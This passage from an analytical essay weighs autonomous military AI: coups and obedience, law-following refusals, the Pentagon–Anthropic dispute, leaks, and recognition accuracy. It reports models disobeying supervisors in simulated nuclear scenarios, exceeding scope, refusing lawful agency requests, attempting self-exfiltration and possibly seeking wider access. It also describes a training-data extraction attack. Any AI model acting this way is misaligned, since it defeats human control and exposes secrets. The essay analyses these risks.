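Evidence from military settings is more limited. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues put 12 language models into simulated high-stakes roles. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. These were text exercises, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results provide little evidence of how often a fielded system would disobey. They do show that models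 can disobey in a military scenario as well as in a hacking test.

Testing could in principle establish that a system stays in scope, but it would take many tests. If testers see no violation in n independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the system could still commit a violation in about 3 percent of missions. To keep the chance of even one violation in 1,000 missions below 5 percent, an army would need a violation rate below about 1 in 20,000, which would take about 60,000 clean runs to establish. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

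Supporters can answer that nobody knows the corresponding rate for soldiers, and that no army could put a platoon through 60,000 trials. Engineers can run that many trials on software and then correct every copy at once. This is a real advantage, but it is a reason to field machines after they pass such tests, and the models in the 2026 tests did not pass them.

### Orders that a system should refuse

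Even if a system recognises its commander, understands the order and keeps within its scope, whether it makes the state safer depends on what the commander orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that obedient AI could help a small group seize power. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally has always needed other people, including soldiers, police and officials. Some of them may refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may not try. Machines loyal to the leader could do the same work without refusing, so replacing people with them removes a safeguard, even if every machine works exactly as its designers intended.

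A system's loyalty might be open, as when a head of state commissions systems that answer to nobody else. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve the state, and that a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI.

To see how much the safeguard might matter, suppose a plot needs five army units and each has an 80 percent chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is 33 percent. If five identical systems replace them and all make the same choice, the chance is 80 percent. Real units do not decide independently, since officers watch one another and refusal can spread. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

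One reply is that people are an unreliable safeguard. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, rescued some of the villagers after landing between them and the troops, but other soldiers kept killing. People also mutiny and disobey lawful orders, and in a typical military coup, disobedient soldiers seize power. Machines that obey only the lawful government would make that kind of coup harder.

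Removing soldiers' discretion protects an elected government from its officers, but it also removes some of the public's protection from the government. Which danger is greater depends on the country. A fragile democracy with a history of military coups has more to gain from machines that only follow orders than a democracy whose president is trying to stay in office illegally.

A more ambitious reply is to build machines that refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They contrast AI agents designed to obey the law with "AI henchmen", which would break it out of loyalty to the person they work for. They think obeying the law matters most for agents that work for governments. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of persons.

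A machine built to follow the law might be better at refusing illegal orders than a frightened conscript, because it has no career to lose and no comrades urging it on. Feaver notes that the American military trains its people to refuse such orders, so armed forces have some familiarity with the idea. But someone has to decide what the machine treats as law. If the ruler's own lawyers can update its legal code, they can change it just before a coup so that the machine treats the coup as lawful. A code that nobody can update would leave the machine enforcing laws that parliament has repealed.

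Outsiders also cannot easily check which orders a machine would refuse. Fujimoto and Benz recall that arms inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25. No comparable measurement can reveal how an AI model would respond to an illegal order it has never received.

A machine that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an army gives 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and its machines refuse 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. They would prevent 95 crimes and wrongly refuse 999 lawful orders. In that case, letting machines refuse orders is worthwhile only if preventing one crime matters more than carrying out about 10.5 lawful orders.

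Refusals would do less harm if the machines sent each refused order to a person for review. In this example, the reviewer would see 1,094 orders, about 1 percent of the total, and the machines could carry out the rest alone. The reviewer would have to be independent of the commander, since a commander who plans a coup would approve his own orders. Review also takes time, so it suits a planned strike much better than defending against a drone raid that reaches a base in 60 seconds.

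### An order to fire on a crowd

Suppose a president whose term has ended orders the army to clear demonstrators from a square and to shoot those who stay. The army can send 200 soldiers or 200 armed drones that all run the same software. If each soldier has a 30 percent chance of refusing, about 60 refuse and 140 shoot. If the drones' software has a 30 percent chance of refusing, there is a 70 percent chance that all 200 drones shoot, and otherwise none do. The average number of shooters is the same in both cases. But some soldiers will almost certainly refuse in public, and their example may persuade others to stop.

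The president could also run the order in a simulation to learn in advance what the drones would do. No comparable test could show whether 200 soldiers would obey. This kind of testing lets a parliament check whether machines would refuse such an order, but it also gives a plotter the same information.

Refusals by people may achieve less than one would expect from the numbers, because a ruler can replace those who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him and sent his army in under other officers. Refusal is a stronger safeguard when many people refuse together than when only one general does.

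A law-following drone ought to refuse a plain order to shoot peaceful demonstrators, so a cunning president would instead order the drones to kill the gunmen in the square and have a loyal official mark the demonstrators as gunmen in the targeting data. The order would then look lawful, and a drone could refuse it only if it checked the facts itself. Soldiers can be deceived in the same way, but they can see whether the people in front of them have guns, and they may know some of the demonstrators.

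A legislature could forbid the drones to fire at people anywhere inside the country. This rule is much easier to program than the law on the use of force, but it would also prevent the drones from firing at an invading army. A country such as Ukraine, which is fighting on its own territory, could not accept it.

### A lawful order resting on false information

Commanders also give bad orders in good faith. On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that several databases still listed the embassy at its former address. An intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

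A fully autonomous system with the same coordinates would presumably have hit the same building. A rule against illegal orders would not have helped, because attacking a military supply headquarters can be lawful and nothing in the data showed that the building was an embassy. The people in the process did not prevent the error either, so the case does not show that keeping people involved is enough. However, one of them had information that was missing from the databases.

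A commander could reduce this danger by stating the facts on which an order depends. For example, the order might be to destroy the headquarters only if the building still appears to be in military use and shows no diplomatic flag. A system that sees a flag and breaks off is doing what the commander would want, so it is not challenging the commander's authority. People who oppose letting machines refuse orders on legal grounds, because they think machines should not judge their superiors, can therefore still want machines to stop when those facts turn out to be false.

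An enemy who learns such conditions can exploit them by hanging a flag on a real headquarters. The commander has to choose between letting deception prevent some legitimate strikes and making some mistaken ones. That choice is easier for a building, which can usually be struck later, than for a launcher that may fire in ten minutes.

### Who may set limits in advance

If nobody can intervene after a commander gives an order, someone has to set the limits beforehand. That could be the legislature, the armed forces or the company that trains the model. The company can have considerable influence because, according to Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

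In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

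Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results under them. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled against the Pentagon under a law on the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under the other law, which covers risks from "any person". That court found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy.

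The D.C. Circuit judges accepted that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied on Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break its terms of use. The majority did not think the law required hostile intent, but the dissenting judge did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

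The dispute mixes two kinds of limit. A contract clause does not stop the software from running, so the company has to object or go to court to enforce it. A refusal the company trains into the model takes effect during the operation. The judges' concern about lives applies much more strongly to the trained refusal, because a commander might discover it only at a critical moment.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A company that can veto lawful operations has a power over national defence that no legislature gave it. But the company may know best what its model cannot do reliably. Models often exceeded their scope in the 2026 tests, so a ban on lethal autonomous use resembles a manufacturer's safety warning. "Any lawful use" is also a loose standard for autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on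 them. A company has a stronger case when it says its product is unfit for a task than when it says the task is wrong, although the Pentagon could still read the warning and decide for itself.

NSPM-11 denies vendors the ability to "prevent use of" military AI systems and directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions lasting up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the directive as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

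That is a plausible reading, but the memorandum does not state it outright. A contractual ban arguably does not "prevent use" the way a trained refusal does. The same policies require AI systems to operate lawfully and forbid unlawful surveillance, so a company that refused to help break the law could argue that it was complying with them.

The government also withdrew limits of its own. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11 for rescinding a Biden-era memorandum, whose accompanying framework had prohibited certain uses of AI, without replacing that framework. NSPM-11 does order a classified annex, which might contain limits the public cannot see.

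The Pentagon could still write refusals into its own specifications without giving any company a veto. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a system that refused a plainly unlawful order would fit that definition. But if the Pentagon alone controls the specifications, it can also delete the refusals, and anyone planning a coup from inside the government would do that first. Requiring a court or a legislative committee to approve each change would apply the two-officer rule to the specification, but it would also slow urgent corrections in wartime.

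## Data exposure

Data exposure means that secret information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, through a leak, a theft or the capture of equipment. It is a separate problem from losing control over how a system behaves. If a spy copies a target list, the drones still fly as ordered, but the enemy may have moved its launchers before they arrive. A jammer that makes a drone turn back changes the drone's behaviour without revealing any secret. A single act can involve both problems, as when an AI agent exceeds its authorised scope by sending a classified file to an outside server.

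### People who leak

Supporters of autonomy point out that many of the worst leaks came from people with authorized network access. If a machine does the work of a thousand analysts, the state can remove a thousand possible leakers by withdrawing their access. The argument holds only if the machine exposes less than those people would have.

Three American cases support the first part.

| Insider | Job and access | What left |
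|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, on a Secret-level network | More than 700,000 documents, about 250,000 of them diplomatic cables |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor who administered computers at the National Security Agency, with Top Secret access | About 1.5 million documents copied, according to a House committee; journalists received far fewer |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Air National Guardsman who maintained networks, with Top Secret access | A few hundred documents, by press accounts, shared in online chat groups |

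All three could read far more than their work required. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2013) explains that a clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. The person should also have a "need to know" the particular material. The networks did not enforce this requirement for each document, so an analyst in Iraq could download embassy cables about countries on other continents. A state could therefore have limited these leaks by enforcing its own rule, without automating anyone's job.

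Of Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, only Manning held a job that full autonomy would clearly have removed. The other two maintained computer systems, and maintainers are the people a state finds hardest to do without. Teixeira kept his access even after his superiors caught him taking notes on classified material and warned him.

Commanders and their advisers can also expose attack plans, even when the weapons are autonomous. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, mistakenly added the editor of The Atlantic to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted the launch times of aircraft that were about to attack the Houthis in Yemen. The same officials would have given an autonomous strike system its orders and could have posted those orders in the chat.

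The number of people who have access today is hard to establish. ClearanceJobs' *how many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) reports that 4.2 million people were eligible for access in 2019, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret, and lists 2019 as the latest year with public figures. Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*, on a hearing in February 2026, still gives "over four million". For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office checked 305 of the government's internal statistics on clearances, including counts of holders, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

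The number of people eligible for access to classified information also overstates how many have it. In 2017, about 1.2 million of the 4.03 million eligible people had no access, according to *Which Jobs Actually Require a Secret Clearance*. Governments can reduce eligibility without automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports that the eligible population fell 17 percent, from 5.1 million in 2013 to 4.25 million in 2015. However, cancelling unused clearances would have prevented few leaks, if any.

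### Everything in one place

Critics dispute the premise that the machine will expose less. Intelligence services divide their secrets into compartments, each open only to those who need it for their work, so that one leaker can give away only a part. A system that replaces many analysts has to read what all of them read. The invasion-warning system is useful because it can combine satellite images, intercepted calls and agents' reports from separate compartments. Someone who steals its files gets all three, along with its assessments, which reveal what the state has failed to notice.

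Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, expect AI systems to have access to much more information than the people they work with, because organisations buy them to process large volumes of data. American practice is moving in this direction. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that the Pentagon has put AI models on classified networks and that its internal AI service, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build there may also work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

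Thefts from ordinary databases show how much one failure can expose. In 2015 two intrusions at the Office of Personnel Management compromised the files of more than 22 million people, which the government had used to vet them for access to secrets, according to GAO. *Pentagon, FBI personnel-data breaches raise questions* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a more recent breach at the Pentagon's personnel data centre exposed about 3 million people and went undetected for months. Digi24's *O breșă de securitate la Pentagon a scos la iveală date sensibile*, citing ABC News, says that a small number of unauthorised users had access from October 2025 to July 2026 and that officials have found no misuse so far. The centre holds more than 60 million records, so the intruders reached about 5 percent of them.

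Both thefts were of personnel records, and neither involved an AI system. They don't show how often an autonomous intelligence system would lose data. But they make it hard to argue that secrets are safe once fewer people can read them, because the intruders did not need to be among those people.

### People and machines compared

Suppose a thousand people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking 5 percent of a state's secrets. The state can expect 0.1 leaks a year, so it loses 0.5 percent of its secrets a year on average. If a single system holds all the secrets and has a 2 percent chance per year of total theft, the average loss is 2 percent a year, four times as much. The system loses less than the thousand people only if its yearly chance of theft is below about 0.5 percent, or one theft in 200 years.

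This assumes that the system needs no people. If 50 maintainers can each copy everything, and they leak as often as the analysts did, the state will lose 0.5 percent a year through them alone. The system would then be no better than the thousand analysts, even if no outsider broke into it.

Dividing data among separate systems changes the result, though not always as expected. Suppose the state builds 20 systems that each hold 5 percent of the data and cannot read each other's files.

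| Arrangement | Chance of any exposure in a year | Average loss | Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with 5% each | 10% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| One system with everything | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 systems, each with its own 2% chance of theft | 33% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20 systems with one shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 systems, 2% chance that a thief reaches one and no more | 2% | 0.1% | 0.005% |

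Splitting data among 20 separate systems leaves the average loss unchanged if each is as likely to be breached as one large system. Some loss becomes common, but a total loss becomes very unlikely. The average falls only if splitting the data also makes theft harder, for example by confining a thief to the system they entered. If all 20 run the same software, one flaw may expose them all at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

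The last column assumes that secrets do more damage in combination, so that a leak ten times as large is a hundred times as harmful. For example, an agent's report may reveal little about its author on its own, but may identify the agent when combined with travel records and intercepted calls. Under this assumption, the single system is 80 times as harmful as the analysts, instead of four times. Compartments then become much more valuable, but they also stop the warning system from making the connections that justified building it. One compromise is to let each part share its conclusions but not its raw material.

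The example probably overstates the risk from people. If about 2.8 million people have had access in a typical year, the three famous leaks between 2010 and 2023 amount to roughly one for every 13 million person-years. Even if there were 100 undetected leaks for each famous one, the yearly chance per person would be about 1 in 130,000, far below the example's 1 in 10,000. However, most people with access could not leak close to 5 percent of the holdings, and nobody has a comparable estimate for machines.

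Supporters reply more convincingly that once a machine reads everything, each person with the same access only adds to the danger. States are already connecting AI to their secret networks while keeping the analysts, which exposes them to both kinds of loss. In the example, the combined risk is about 2.5 percent a year, and removing the analysts would lower it to 2 percent.

That argument supports letting fewer analysts browse large databases, but it hardly applies to people who approve actions such as strikes. An officer who approves a strike needs only the file on one target. If 100 approvers each see 0.01 percent of the holdings and leak as often as the analysts, they would leak an average of 0.0001 percent of the holdings a year.

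### Stolen models

A thief can steal a system's model as well as the files the system reads. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and physical break-ins, and described five levels of security. According to the report, the highest level, meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states, would take years to reach and require government help.

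Developers have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. Copying out a one-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second takes about nine days, which gives guards a chance to notice. The same limit does little to protect the secrets in the database, which can be as small as an agent's name. At that speed, a 100-kilobyte report leaves in less than a tenth of a second, and 1.5 million such reports in about 33 hours.

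A newer worry is that a model might attempt to copy its own weights elsewhere, which is called self-exfiltration. Pistillo and colleagues include such attempts among behaviours that researchers have observed in tests, but add that such behaviour in controlled, adversarial settings does not necessarily carry over to real use.

### Memorised secrets

An attacker may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it, without access to the original database. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model, some of which contained names and telephone numbers. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training text, partly by telling it to repeat a single word forever. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B,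 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, although most models had not memorised most of the books tested.

A model is more likely to reproduce text word for word if that text appears many times in its training data. A code name or a source's location that recurs in thousands of reports is therefore at greater risk of exposure than a report that an agency wrote once and filed.

Memorisation undermines compartments because permissions apply to files, and a model's weights do not divide into files. Once a model has trained on a document, an agency cannot easily stop it from drawing on that document, even when the user is not allowed to open it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, developers have reportedly used Pentagon data in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a general model to particular work, but they do not say whether any of the data was classified.

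Engineers can avoid most of this exposure by keeping secrets out of the training data. The system then looks up documents when it needs them, and ordinary permissions limit which ones it can open. When a person is using the system, it can apply that person's permissions. A fully autonomous system has no user once it receives its order, so its designers must give it permissions of its own. If they give it the commander's, it may be able to read nearly everything on every mission. They could instead grant access only to the files the current order requires, such as those on one stretch of coast, and revoke it when the mission ends.

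### Suppliers and the Pentagon's 2026 rules

A state that buys its models also depends on the companies that train them and run the computers. Replacing cleared analysts with a commercial system can give access to engineers and administrators whom the state did not choose. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified NSA documents in 2013, worked for a contractor. Running the model on government computers reduces this exposure but does not remove it, since someone still has to install updates and investigate faults.

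New Pentagon rules on AI-assisted software development took effect in September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) links them to officials' concern that sensitive information might leak through commercial AI tools. The rules forbid Department of Defense staff to enter non-public information, including code, schematics and documentation, into a generative AI tool unless it resides on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it for its personnel.

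Suppliers of tools for developing the department's proprietary software must also guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or users' prompts, or train public or outside models on them. Designated authorities must be able to audit the tools' use. The tools' makers must have followed the cybersecurity requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025).

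These rules are sensible for a programmer who might paste secret code into a public chatbot, but they do less to address the concentration of data. The ban on training covers models outside the department, so it would not stop the department from training an internal model on data from several compartments and offering it to people cleared for only one. A contract gives the government a claim against a company that misuses its data, but it does not prevent others from stealing that data from the company. The rules on AI are part of an instruction on software, so they do not settle what an autonomous intelligence system may collect or combine.

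The same instruction also tells components to make their source code and algorithms discoverable and reusable across the department by default, with limits for classified material and need to know. Reuse saves money and lets more people find mistakes, but it also lets more people copy the code.

### Captured drones

A drone that works without a radio link is protected from jamming, but it must carry its own recognition software, its map and at least part of its orders. If it is lost, the enemy can find more in the wreckage than in that of a remotely piloted drone, which can leave much of this information at base because the pilot recognises the target and knows the plan.

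States study the systems they capture. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft that closely resembled it. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U attack drone and reported that it used a small Nvidia computer to find targets. Cheap drones also give the enemy many chances to recover one intact. If 1 percent of 10,000 drones come down intact, that leaves 100 to study, and one may be enough if they all carry the same model.

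Encryption helps protect a drone's data while the drone is switched off, but to use its target model in flight, the drone must decrypt it, so it has to carry the key. Designers can keep the key in memory that clears when the power fails, or have the drone erase itself after a crash. Either safeguard can fail if the enemy brings the drone down gently with its battery still connected.

Storing less data on the drone is a more dependable safeguard. The drone on the coast road needs to recognise a few types of launcher and know the limits of one search area, but it does not need the reports the commander used to decide where to look. Its location data will be worthless within a day or two if the launchers keep moving. But the recognition model stays valuable for as long as the force uses it, because an opponent can study it to learn what the drone looks for. A state that wants to limit exposure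 should therefore be more willing to lose a simple drone over enemy territory than one that carries a general-purpose model trained on intelligence reports.

### Treating AI systems as insiders

Security services have spent decades trying to manage insiders, people who might abuse their access, and some researchers want to apply the same methods to AI. Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, an AI researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argue that the definition of a human insider also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". But Pistillo and colleagues found that American rules for insider programmes mostly cover "a person" or "personnel", so an agency may have no procedure for an AI model that leaks information.

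Agencies can vet a model as they vet staff, but with different checks. They cannot investigate its debts, travel or friends, but they can examine who trained it, on what data, and how it behaves in tests. Only testing is easier with a model than with a person, because an agency can repeat the same temptation thousands of times. Vetting results can also go out of date faster for a model than for a person, since an update can change the model overnight. The agency should therefore repeat the full vetting before adopting each major update.

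The rule of least access, which gives each insider only the access the job requires, also applies to AI systems. Martin and Mercer warn of "privilege creep", in which employees keep old permissions as they gain new ones, and think an AI system might persuade a manager to give it more. An agency can withdraw a system's permissions automatically after each task. Even if the agency had cancelled Snowden's account in time, he would have remembered a good deal of what he had read. An AI system can be made to forget more easily, provided nobody has trained the model on the material.

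An autonomous system can record every document it opens and, unlike a human employee, cannot carry a paper copy home. But somebody has to examine the record. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues notice when someone behaves oddly. This could catch a fault that affects only one vendor's model, but each additional model also gives another supplier's product access to the secrets.

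In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, the same two researchers predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. Their later paper says only that AI insiders might be harder to find. The weaker claim is easier to defend because a model may conceal its purposes but usually acts on computers its owner controls.

Other methods of preventing leaks by people do not carry over to AI systems. The threat of prison or disgrace may deter a person from selling secrets, but there is little reason to expect it to deter a model. The only counterpart Martin and Mercer find is deterring outsiders who might tamper with the model. A manager who notices that an employee has money troubles or a grievance can also talk to them and may prevent a leak by helping, but nobody yet knows what the corresponding early signs would be in an AI system.

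Pistillo and colleagues exaggerate when they call the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable". Analysts differ in temperament and opinions, so an approach that recruits one will usually fail with the next, whereas copies of a model share the same weaknesses. The paper's recommendations are sounder than this claim, and include testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding beforehand which behaviour will end its access.

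A state could also use similar tools to monitor its human insiders. In 2014, continuous evaluation of cleared staff existed only in small pilot projects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014), but American agencies now routinely enrol people in continuous vetting. *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from the intelligence industry association INSA, describes software that learns how each employee normally logs in and opens files, then flags departures from that pattern. INSA warns that such software raises false alarms, that skilled insiders may evade it and that intrusive monitoring damages morale, so it wants people to judge every alert.

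If monitoring halved the analysts' leaks in the earlier example, their average loss would fall to 0.25 percent a year, and an autonomous system would have to be twice as secure to match them. But the monitoring software's record of what every analyst reads would be a guide to the state's secrets, and so another target for thieves.

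## Predictive performance

An autonomous system can follow orders and keep information secure but still make wrong predictions. Whether it is wrong more often than the people it replaces depends on what it has to predict. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, for example, analysts had to recognise vehicles in satellite images of the border area, forecast whether Russia would attack, and foresee how Ukraine would respond. American intelligence correctly forecast the attack, but Russian planners and many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

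Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct. A miss is a failure to detect something that is there, and a false alarm is a detection of something that isn't. Calibration matters when a judgment comes with a probability. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

### Recognising objects

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software, and later extended it to other imagery. In tests made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

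*Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reported an earlier and higher figure of about 80 percent accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began. Accuracy depends on the images and on what the software has to tell apart. It is easier, for example, to distinguish a vehicle from a building than a tank from a lorry. The lower later figure therefore does not necessarily mean that Maven got worse.

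Some military trials have been very easy. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, in which soldiers and Marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to identify an inflatable tank in the open. Such a test can show that software finds tank-shaped objects, but not that it can tell a tank from a decoy.

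No armed force seems to have published a similar comparison for a system from 2025 or 2026. Image recognition has improved since the Maven tests, so the gap between soldiers and software may have narrowed or reversed, but outsiders cannot check this.

Accuracy also leaves out quantity, where software has its clearest advantage. Suppose software examines 1,000 objects in an hour and identifies 60 percent correctly, while a soldier examines 30 and identifies 84 percent correctly. The software makes 600 correct identifications and 400 mistakes, compared with about 25 correct identifications and 5 mistakes for the soldier. The software is far more useful if the commander only wants to know where to point a better camera, but 400 mistakes an hour would be disastrous if a missile followed each identification.

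### Snow, desert and camouflage

Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 percent in snow. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Snow hides edges and shadows that a model may have learned to rely on, though most people would still recognise a snow-covered tank.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this weakness "brittleness" and give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a less obvious version, engineers might train a model on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test. The adjustments gradually fit the model to Europe, and its performance in the tropics declines unnoticed.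 The paper is an argument and contains no new tests, so it doesn't show how large these losses are in current weapons.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow. If snow appears in 10 percent of the test images, its test score is 88.5 percent. In a winter campaign with snow on 80 percent of days, the same detector's accuracy would be 43 percent.

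Camouflage and improvised armour also change what a model has to recognise. Since 2024, Russian crews have built metal sheds over some of their tanks to protect them from drones. A person who sees a shed moving towards a trench can work out that there is a tank inside, even if they have never seen a tank covered this way. A model trained on photographs of ordinary tanks might not recognise the covered tank until engineers collected new images and retrained the model, but one update could then correct every drone in the force.

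That advantage depends on someone discovering the failure. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), Cummings, an engineering professor, expects AI weapons to share the problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that appear only in rare circumstances. Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges because simulation alone could miss such failures. A simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought of. Cummings prefers strict testing to a ban on AI weapons, but considers generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

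### When hostile vehicles are rare

Even a detector that works exactly as it did in testing can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it watches 100,000 vehicles on a coast road, 100 of them hostile, and it catches 99 percent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would then flag 99 hostile vehicles and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its 1,098 alarms would be right.

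The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing looked for is among all the cases examined. If p is the base rate, c the share of hostile vehicles the detector catches, and f the share of harmless vehicles it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

The same detector does very differently as the base rate rises.

| Hostile vehicles | Alarms per 100,000 vehicles | Alarms that are right |
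|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,098 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,980 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,800 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 99% |

A commander cannot judge a detector from its error rates alone, because the share of false alarms also depends on how many vehicles are hostile. If intelligence shows that half the vehicles in a column are hostile, nearly all the detector's alarms will be correct. If the same detector searches ordinary traffic on the coast road, where about one vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, ten out of eleven alarms will be false. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The detector classifies about 99 percent of the vehicles on the road correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9 percent of the time because so few vehicles are hostile.

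For 90 percent of alarms on that road to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,000 harmless vehicles. A second sensor could also help. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines only the 1,098 flagged vehicles, and its errors are independent of the camera's. It would confirm 98 of the hostile vehicles and about 10 of the harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the confirmed alarms would be right. The radar would add nothing if it made the same mistakes as the camera, such as classifying a farm trailer as a launcher.

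Base rates alone don't show that a person must check every alarm, as critics sometimes argue, because they affect people's alarms too. Someone who correctly identified 84 percent of hostile vehicles and 84 percent of harmless ones would raise about 16,000 false alarms on the same road, and only about 1 in 190 of their alarms would be right. How much a person's second look would add is a separate question from how accurate the person or the system is alone. The example does show that a 99 percent score doesn't justify letting a system attack whatever it flags in ordinary traffic.

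### How well analysts forecast events

The most careful measurement suggests that intelligence analysts forecast well and that machines could do worse. Supporters of autonomy can easily conclude the opposite, because critics of intelligence agencies remember their failures, such as the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

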